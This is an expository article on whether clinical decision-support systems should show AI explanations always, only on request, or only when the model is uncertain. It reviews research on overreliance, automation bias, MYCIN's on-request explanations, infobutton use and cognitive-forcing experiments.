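# Showing AI explanations to clinicians only on request or when the model is uncertain

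## What selective explanation is meant to achieve

Designers of selective explanation want to show clinicians only the explanations that could improve a decision. Clinical decision support software gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. It can also add an explanation, meaning information about why it gave this output for this case. For example, the software might label each of a radiologist's sixty chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no finding" and place a coloured patch over the part of the lung that weighed most in the label. If the radiologist needs ten seconds to compare each patch with the image underneath, sixty patches take ten minutes. On most scans the explanation doesn't improve the decision, because the label is right and the radiologist would have agreed with it anyway. On a few scans the label is wrong,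 but the radiologist doesn't know in advance which ones.

(American law uses the term more narrowly. Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device in 2016, but the exemption leaves out software that analyses medical images, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The radiologist's tool is decision support in the ordinary sense and a device in the legal one.)

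### Kinds of explanation and when to show them

Coloured patches on the image are the most common kind of explanation in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Of these, 37 used methods that assign importance to regions of the image or to other inputs. The most common method, Grad-CAM, builds a heatmap from the signals in the last image-processing layer of a neural network.

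When the input is a patient record instead of an image, the explanation can be a list of feature weights, which show how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. For example, a high lactate might raise the predicted risk and a normal blood pressure might lower it. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate these weights by altering the inputs and observing how the prediction changes. Other systems show similar past cases or a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the prediction. A system can also explain its reasoning in a written sentence or paragraph. Any of these explanations can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, warns that heatmaps, feature weights and written rationales tend to make a system look more interpretable than it is.

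A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. It helps to distinguish confidence from an explanation, because confidence measures how likely the answer is to be right but gives no reason for it. Some researchers, including Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, nevertheless count a stated probability as an explanation. Confidence can also be used to decide when to show an explanation.

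A designer has three main display policies to choose from. An always-on explanation appears with every recommendation, so the radiologist gets sixty. An on-request explanation appears only when the clinician asks for it, usually with a click. An uncertainty-triggered explanation appears, or becomes fuller, when the model's confidence falls below a set threshold. If the threshold is 90% and twenty scans fall below it, the radiologist sees twenty explanations and saves nearly seven minutes. On-request and uncertainty-triggered displays are both types of adaptive explanation, whose appearance or content depends on the request, the case, the model's confidence or the user. An on-request system relies on the clinician having a doubt, while an uncertainty-triggered system relies on the model's confidence being low in the cases that need explaining. Most of the arguments for and against selective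 display concern this difference.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or reject it. The table lists the four combinations, using the terms as defined in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
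| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is following wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers have to measure it case by case, because overall accuracy doesn't show it. If software gives a yes-or-no diagnosis on 100 scans and is right on 90, a radiologist who accepts every label makes 90 correct diagnoses and overrelies on the software in ten cases. A second radiologist rejects eight of the ten wrong labels but also eight of the correct ones. This radiologist also makes 90 correct diagnoses, with two cases of overreliance and eight of underreliance. The first radiologist needs help spotting wrong labels, while the second mainly needs help recognizing correct ones.

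A clinician can agree with a system without relying on it, as when a radiologist has already seen the pneumonia before the system labels it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticises simple agreement measures for failing to separate the two. Researchers usually address this by recording the person's answer before and after the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) then looks at the cases where only the first answer or only the advice was right. A person over-relies by switching from a right answer to wrong advice, and under-relies by keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

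How often people follow good advice and how often they resist bad advice can change independently, which is why *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) proposes a measure with two dimensions instead of a single score. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain came from participants following more of the correct advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

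Clinicians are largely missing from this line of research. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used novices and only two recruited people with relevant expertise. The definitions apply fairly easily to medicine, but the effects may be larger or smaller among clinicians.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Many studies of medical AI ask clinicians how much they trust the system and treat a higher score as a success. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with automated machinery, distinguishes trust from reliance. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that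 using it takes more effort than it saves, and both situations are familiar on a hospital ward.

Health care studies also report better attitudes toward AI more often than changes in behavior. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 of 57 studies reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system, and only 11 reported a positive change in what clinicians did. Part of that gap may exist because it is easier to hand out a questionnaire than to observe decisions. Still, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found the same pattern within one study. Users welcomed the explanations but did not accept significantly more or fewer recommendations because of them. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking.

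Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. It is one cause of overreliance, but a clinician can also follow wrong advice after checking it carefully, because the case is hard. The problem predates modern AI. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also cite the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In medicine, time pressure makes automation bias more worrying. The law firm AGG reports in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* that the US Food and Drug Administration highlights the risk especially in time-sensitive situations.

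Reviews disagree about how often explanations raise trust. Ud Din and colleagues found 33 imaging studies that measured trust explicitly. Explanations raised it in 24, had mixed effects in seven, made no difference in one and lowered it in one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered ten studies of trust-related attitudes. Explanations raised these in four, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. In an earlier review, also of ten studies, Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in five, had no effect in three and could raise or lower it in two, depending on the explanation.

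The difference probably comes largely from which studies each team included. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the median study had ten clinicians, 20 of the 51 studies were descriptive with no comparison condition, and the reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias. The more even split therefore seems more reliable.

An increase in trust is also not obviously good. In two of the three studies where Jackson and colleagues found a decrease, trust fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice, which is what a hospital would want. One cannot tell from an average trust score whether clinicians trusted wrong advice less or lost trust in a system that works.

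### The case for showing fewer explanations

The simplest argument for selective explanation is that it saves reading time. Reading an explanation adds seconds to every case, and the benefit can be small. In one of the stronger studies that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans went from 82.5% accuracy to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised accuracy to 88.5%, but the extra gain was not statistically significant. Clinicians seem to weigh the time against the benefit themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that delayed a decision or seemed redundant. If explanations are always shown, clinicians may therefore read fewer of them than the designers expect.

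Clinicians also say they want a choice. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia, and seven of them asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. They saw little need for explanations of bed allocations or routine blood tests, and more need in complicated cases and for junior staff. Senior clinicians looked for an explanation mainly when the output differed from what they expected. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, likewise found that not everyone wanted explanations. However, these stated preferences don't show whether clinicians would make good decisions about when to see an explanation.

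A related argument concerns alert fatigue, in which people receive so many warnings that they start to ignore them. It seems plausible that people could tire of explanations in the same way, and that rarer explanations would get more attention. The argument has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. Rahman's interviewees linked alarm fatigue to false alarms, not explanations.

The most serious argument for selective explanation is that explanations can persuade people of things that are false. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which clinicians were more likely to do worse when the AI was wrong, because explanations made the wrong recommendation more convincing. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy prescribing in which practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them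 spot the incorrect ones. If this is the usual effect, each explanation of a wrong recommendation does harm, and showing fewer explanations reduces overreliance as well as saving time.

But this argument is hard to reconcile with showing explanations only when the model is uncertain. Explanations would then appear in the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong, which is where any persuasive effect would be most harmful. The policy only makes sense if explanations of low-confidence advice help clinicians to scrutinise it. Jackson and colleagues found one directly relevant study, in which experts benefited from explanations of low-certainty recommendations but non-experts did not. That result is also a problem for the policy, because Rahman's interviewees thought junior staff needed explanations most.

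### The case against

An on-request system fails when the clinician doesn't ask for an explanation that would have helped. Clinicians mostly ask when they disagree with the advice. If the advice is right, a good explanation can help them avoid a mistake, so on-request display has a reasonable chance of reducing underreliance. It is less likely to reduce overreliance. A tired radiologist who glances at a wrong label and finds it plausible has no reason to request an explanation, and automation bias consists of this absence of doubt. Clinicians who do ask may still not scrutinize the advice. In interviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, some of the physicians and pharmacists used explanations only to confirm what they already thought.

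Uncertainty-triggered display doesn't depend on the clinician's alertness, but it shows no explanation when the model gives a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. This can happen even when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. Suppose the forty scans above the radiologist's 90% threshold all carry a confidence of 95%, and the model is perfectly calibrated. About two of the forty labels will still be wrong, and neither will trigger an explanation. Once the radiologist has learned how the system behaves, a missing explanation also becomes a sign that the label is safe. Jackson and colleagues found one study that hints at this danger. Showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the stated certainty was high.

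Combining the two policies, so that the clinician can still open an explanation when the model is confident, covers some of these gaps. It does not help when the model is confident but wrong and the clinician notices nothing amiss. An always-on system would show an explanation in that case. How much selective display loses by comparison depends on whether that explanation would have exposed the error, which researchers have rarely checked. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect against automation bias. Two found that they did, both using designs built for the purpose. One of these added deliberate friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Of the remaining four studies, one found no effect, one found that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in right and wrong predictions alike, and two found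 harm. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on examples that the researchers had included because the AI got them wrong.

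## Expert systems and health records that explained when asked

On-request explanation is the oldest kind of explanation in medical AI. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning it reasoned with if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists, not with patterns learned from data. It asked the doctor questions about the patient. The doctor could respond to each one with another question, and MYCIN gave explanations only when the doctor asked.

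### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how this worked. In a typical MYCIN rule, if an organism grown from a patient's sample is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

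MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about identity. If a rule depended on a fact that MYCIN didn't have yet, finding that fact became a subgoal with rules of its own. If no rule could supply the fact, MYCIN asked the doctor. The program recorded these steps in a tree, with each subgoal below the rule that required it. The WHY command moved up this tree from a question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that supported it.

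In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, after the doctor has already answered 14 questions. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and lists the facts already established, which are that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, a rule gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and prints the rule that uses the category to identify the organism.

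The doctor then goes down the tree by asking HOW MYCIN reached its conclusion about oxygen. MYCIN names the rule it used, which gave 0.8 for this conclusion and 0.2 for the alternative that the organism lives only without oxygen. When the doctor asks HOW it got the Gram stain result, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN's explanations were easy to produce because its builders had composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence. The explanations consisted of the same rules that had produced the advice, whereas a heatmap only estimates which inputs influenced a neural network's output. But a doctor who doubted that the place of infection mattered could see only that a rule used it and how much weight the rule gave it, not the medical reason behind the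 rule.

Doctors typed WHY while MYCIN was still gathering facts, often before there was any recommendation to accept or reject, which is unusual by today's standards. To challenge a conclusion, the doctor could type a question in English, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. In one example, a user asks how MYCIN concluded that an organism is *E. coli*. The answer lists the user's own earlier suggestion, entered with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules that raised the cumulative certainty to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. This would help someone decide whether to trust the conclusion, since it shows that part of the evidence was the user's own guess. But asking took some effort, because the program recognized about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, and the user had to refer to the organism by its label in the consultation.

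MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so its builders could show which questions a doctor could ask it, but not how often a busy doctor would ask them.

### What physicians said they wanted

Physicians did at least say they wanted explanations. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians about computer systems that give advice on patients. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated local physicians who had not registered; they were the 41% who responded to a mailed questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives six of them.

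| The system should... | Mean rating by physicians |
|---|---|
| be able to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 demands, well ahead of freedom from error. The order stayed the same when half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, although their ratings had risen overall.

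Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject even a very accurate system if it gave advice dogmatically. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their data. The respondents rated features in the abstract and didn't have to choose between an accurate system and one that explained itself. More than half had also been interested enough in medical computing to sign up for a course on it.

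The physicians' top demand was that a system be *able* to explain its decisions, and an on-request system meets that demand as well as an always-on one. A physician could give it the highest rating and still want to read an explanation only once a month. The survey is good evidence that physicians wanted explanations to be available, but it contains no evidence about how often they would use them.

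The physicians' low rating for ease of use, 0.35, looks odd in hindsight, because effort turned out to matter a great deal. The 29 nonphysicians who returned the questionnaire, who worked in medical research or medical computing, rated it at 1.19, perhaps because they had more experience of such systems and knew better how tiresome they could be. Teach and Shortliffe advised designers to avoid adding to the physician's working time and to make routine use as easy as pressing a button.

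They also recommended that explanations be "understandable and persuasive" and that systems adapt them to the user's background knowledge. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) experimented with a prototype that tailored its explanations in this way, an early adaptive design that responded to the user rather than to the model's confidence. In 1981 the worry was that physicians would reject good advice, so an explanation that persuaded them counted as a success. The aim has since changed, because a persuasive explanation causes overreliance when the advice is wrong.

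### When people ask for an explanation

For years after MYCIN, designers of expert systems largely assumed that users would read explanations and benefit from them. In a 1993 doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal objected that there was no evidence for either assumption. Researchers then began to record when people asked for explanations. Most of this work concerns financial analysis, not medicine, so it is a better guide to what makes people ask than to how often clinicians would.

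In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed experiments and theory to work out when explanations are useful and how a system should provide them. They found that explanations matter to users when something in the output looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to help solve the problem. Even then, people seem not to use an explanation that takes too much effort to get.

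According to the effort argument, users must spend time and attention on getting an explanation before they know whether it will be worth it. Later experiments on AI advice have examined this effort more directly. Users have more reason to ask when an output surprises them, because they expect to gain more from the explanation, or when the explanation is easier to reach. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended showing explanations automatically where this can be done unobtrusively, and otherwise putting them behind hypertext links. They also wanted explanations to concern the specific case instead of being generic. Their advice doesn't favour on-request display in itself, since it supports showing an explanation from the start if it is short and easy to ignore.

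The best evidence on how effort affects the use of explanations comes from Mao's 1995 thesis, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*. Mao built two versions of a financial-analysis system that contained the same information, one with hypertext explanations and the other with linear text, and tested them with 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. With hypertext, both groups requested significantly more of the deeper explanations, which supplied the domain knowledge behind the advice, and made more accurate decisions. Since the content was the same, the difference must come from how people reached the explanations. If clinicians rarely open an explanation, a designer should therefore check how hard it is to open before concluding that they don't want it.

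Gregor discussed joint problem solving in connection with a field experiment on 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. She expected people to need explanations more when they solve a problem jointly with the machine, because they can't do their part without understanding what it has done. She linked this to a paradox seen in online help, where people are too intent on finishing a task to stop and learn what would help them finish it. Clinicians short of time face much the same problem.

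The evidence on surprise is less clear. In Dhaliwal's experiment, 80 novices and experts made financial judgments with the help of an expert system. They opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system very strongly or very little, and more when their agreement was in between. Explanation use therefore did not rise steadily with disagreement.

If clinicians behave the same way, a radiologist who is certain that a correct label is wrong may not ask for an explanation, perhaps because the system no longer seems worth consulting. Clinicians who find wrong advice convincing may not ask either. On-request explanations would then mainly help clinicians who are undecided, and would reduce underreliance less than clinicians' habit of asking when they disagree would suggest.

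Dhaliwal also compared explanations given before the system's conclusions with explanations given after them. People used the later explanations significantly more, and those who used them more made more accurate judgments but did not rate them as more useful. People who used the earlier explanations more rated them as more useful, but their judgments were no more accurate. Participants chose how many explanations to open, so some of the gain in accuracy may reflect more careful people opening more of them. Still, the result counts in favour of placing explanations next to the recommendation rather than next to the questions that lead up to it, where MYCIN's WHY placed them.

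### Infobuttons and the limits of availability

Hospitals later adopted infobuttons, which come close to what Gregor and Benbasat recommended. An infobutton is a small link inside an electronic health record, for example next to a drug's name. According to *Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment*, when a clinician clicks the link, the record system sends the context of the click to a separate program called the infobutton manager. The manager looks up that context in its own knowledge base and returns links to relevant outside reference sources. A clinician who clicks next to a drug in a patient's medication list might get a page on its dosage without having to leave the record and type a search.

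Infobuttons link to general medical knowledge and don't explain why a system gave a certain output for a particular patient. But like an on-request explanation, they take one click and show content that depends on the case. They also serve a real need. According to studies cited in the same article, clinicians have about one question for every two patients they see, and more than 60% of these questions go unanswered.

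Clinicians with that many questions won't necessarily use a tool that could answer them. *Long-Term Patterns of Online Evidence Retrieval Use in General Practice* followed doctors for a year after they gained access to an online search system, and compared their use with ten earlier studies of Medline, the main database of medical research articles, in hospitals and clinics. In eight of the ten, clinicians made between 0.3 and 3.5 searches per person per month. The doctor with ten questions a day would have about 200 in a month of 20 working days, so even the highest rate would cover fewer than one question in fifty. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different groups of clinicians and searching a database takes far more effort than clicking an infobutton. Some of the questions will also have been easier to ask a colleague.

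The other two Medline studies found much higher rates, 6.7 and 12.5 searches per month, but they lasted only 2.7 months and two weeks. Use also fell after the first four weeks of the year-long study. People probably try a new tool and then return to their habits. If so, a trial lasting a few weeks would overstate how often clinicians keep asking for explanations. Clinicians' own accounts can also be inaccurate. In earlier surveys they reported doing 45% of their searching outside practice hours, but 79% of the searches logged by this system took place between nine and five.

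Clinicians may use a more convenient product much more often. *Segmenting Clinicians’ Usage Patterns of a Digital Health Tool in Resource-Limited Settings* analysed a year of clicks on UpToDate, an online reference work that summarises the evidence on clinical questions. Of the 1,681 clinicians enrolled, 249 (15%) never used it. The others had a median of 187 sessions in the year, or about one every two days, but their use was very uneven. Among them, 38% had 100 sessions or fewer, while 43 people had more than 1,200 each and together accounted for at least an eighth of all sessions.

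The same could easily happen with explanations on request. A hospital can give every clinician the button, but a minority may open most of the explanations, and they may not be the clinicians most likely to follow wrong advice. Low use is not necessarily a failure. A radiologist who opens three explanations out of sixty has used the system well if those three include the wrong labels, but badly if all three labels were right. To find out which happened, a hospital would have to compare its click logs with the correct diagnosis for each scan.

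## An experiment that made people ask for the AI's help

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people who have to ask for an AI's help use it better than people who get it automatically. To do this, they decided in advance which advice would be wrong. They recruited 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One of their designs hid the AI's recommendation and explanation behind a button.

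The researchers suspected that people rarely check each explanation for faulty reasoning, because this takes effort. They thought most people instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. An explanation might then improve that impression without anyone checking its content.

The researchers borrowed a technique from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think the problem through instead of going with their first impression. For example, a hospital might give doctors a checklist, have them pause before settling on a diagnosis, or ask them to explicitly rule out an alternative.

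### The meal task

Participants saw photographs of meals. In each meal they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten items, so a person guessing at random would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both choices right 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI instead of training a model, which let them control its mistakes. It found the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and recommended replacing a different one that was already low in carbohydrate. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible substitutes, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. A careful participant could therefore catch a mistake, for example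 by noticing that the list left out the rice.

Some participants worked without AI. Others used one of two ordinary designs, which showed the recommendation and explanation immediately. (One of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was uncertain.) The three cognitive forcing designs gave the same help in a less convenient way:

- On request: participants saw only the meal until they clicked a button to see the AI's suggestion.
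- Answer first: participants chose an answer, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their minds.
- Wait: participants spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image, and then saw its output.

Each participant tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, of which the AI got three wrong.

Clicking the button showed both the recommendation and its explanation, so participants who didn't click had no advice to follow or reject. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the recommendation is always visible and only the explanation is optional.

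### Less overreliance, but no gain in accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results of the two ordinary designs and of the three forcing designs.

| Share of answers | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
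| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its explanation chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI. Forcing recovered some of this loss and reduced overreliance on the AI for this choice from 64% to 48%. For the complete answer, including the substitute, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

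Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, so participants' losses when the AI was right must have roughly offset their gains when it was wrong. The averages imply that, when the advice was correct, participants removed the right ingredient in about 72% of cases under the ordinary designs and about 67% under the forcing designs. The lower overreliance probably came with some extra underreliance. Both groups would have done better on this choice by accepting every recommendation, because the recommendations were right 75% of the time.

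Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people in the on-request design clicked the button. Someone who rarely clicked was mostly working without AI and would avoid following wrong advice by not seeing it, so a low rate of overreliance could come from ignoring the AI or from scrutinising it well. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for the AI's advice to waiting for it. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, since each person saw only three wrong recommendations per design.

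Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a set of experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In the first experiment, 80 participants judged 160 pairs. The AI's verdict was always visible for half of the pairs, and participants could press a key to see it for the other half. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Participants were about equally accurate either way, but they followed the AI more when they had asked for its verdict, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure.

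The next experiment offered similarity ratings, which gave the AI's estimate of how alike the two faces were as a percentage. People who asked for these ratings followed the AI less, which reduced overreliance. This suggests that the effect of asking depends on what information people receive. From the experiments as a whole, Kokje and colleagues concluded that delaying advice or making it optional can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject more correct advice.

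### What people thought of the forcing designs

Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Buçinca said participants disliked the interventions, though the averages suggest the dislike was fairly mild.

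The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and like it less. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a downside of making people think. But noticing that an AI keeps overlooking the rice is also a good reason to trust it less, so some of the lower ratings may come from catching its mistakes. A hospital that chose the design its clinicians preferred could end up with the one that makes the AI's errors hardest to notice.

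### Why forcing helped some people more

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the upper half. In the lower half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

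A plausible reason is that forcing only gives people an opportunity to think. During a 30-second wait, one person might work out an answer and compare it with the AI's, while another might look away and accept whatever appears. Earlier research found that people with a high need for cognition seek out more information and process it more deeply, while others rely more on surface cues, such as the authority of the source.

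The gap between the two halves is less clear than it first looks. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, when the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half, nearly the same gain. Buçinca and colleagues tested each half separately and don't report a test of whether the gains differed. With forcing, average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 in the upper half, which seemed to benefit most, and stayed at 3.93 in the lower half.

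If the pattern is real, it adds to the worry that the clinicians who request explanations are not the ones who most need them.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as partly a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting it unchecked takes no effort but risks error. People will check an explanation if doing so is easier than solving the task themselves and being right matters enough to justify the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in many earlier experiments, including the one with the meal task, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so having one made little difference.

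They give no formula for this choice, but a simple inequality describes much of it. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting wrong advice, and *c* the time and effort checking takes. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose checking takes a radiologist ten seconds and reveals half of all errors. If 5% of labels are wrong, checking is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than 400 seconds of the radiologist's time. If 30% are wrong, the threshold falls to about 67 seconds. This is the best argument for showing explanations when the model is uncertain, since those are the cases where *p* is high. Showing them on request slightly raises *c*, because the radiologist has to click. Neither policy helps if *d* is close to zero, because checking would then reveal very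 few errors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

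In the first experiment, the highlighted path did not clearly change overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected an effect in the 25-by-25 mazes. It reduced overreliance in the 50-by-50 mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone. The second experiment compared the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right..."), which are much more tedious to check. People overrelied more with written directions than with the highlighted path, and written directions did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation.

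The researchers then made errors very easy to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people used this version. In a fourth experiment, people overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose whether to solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find the amount at which the person liked both options equally. People most valued the explanations that saved them the most work. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

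These results support showing explanations selectively, but the benefit came in cases that were hard for the person, while an uncertainty-triggered system selects cases that are hard for the model. A scan can be easy for a radiologist and hard for the model, or the reverse, so the policy works best when the same cases are hard for both.

The maze experiments also complicate the findings on need for cognition. The trait made no clear difference in the hardest mazes. In the medium-difficulty mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations reduced overreliance less among people who scored high on the trait. That would make sense if easy explanations mainly help people who would otherwise avoid effort, by saving them some, whereas forcing mainly helps those willing to make the effort it demands.

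### Showing only part of an explanation

A designer could also give people part of an explanation and leave them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

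Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. If extra mental effort protected people from overreliance, we would expect partial explanations to have reduced it more than full ones. The result fits the cost-benefit account more easily, because a complete path is simpler to check than a path with gaps. However, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations in this experiment, which doesn't match the exploratory result from the mazes.

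### From online participants to clinicians

The participants in these experiments had little reason to try hard. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, and they excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because they repeatedly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. Physicians have more at stake and know more about the task, but in the experiments reported in *Do as AI say*, physicians at all levels of expertise also often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with it.

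The cost-benefit account probably applies broadly to clinicians, but it doesn't predict whether they will check more or less than online participants. The possible harm to a patient makes checking more valuable, while a full waiting room leaves less time for it. Expertise makes checking easier, but it also makes it easier to solve the case without looking at the explanation.

The most encouraging maze results are the least likely to carry over to medicine, because a highlighted path contains everything needed to verify the answer and a heatmap on a chest X-ray doesn't. A model can highlight the correct part of the lung and still mistake a scar for pneumonia. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlighted image regions give incomplete information about how a model works, and that feature weights don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is true. In the inequality, *d* was close to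 one for the mazes but may be quite low for many medical explanations.

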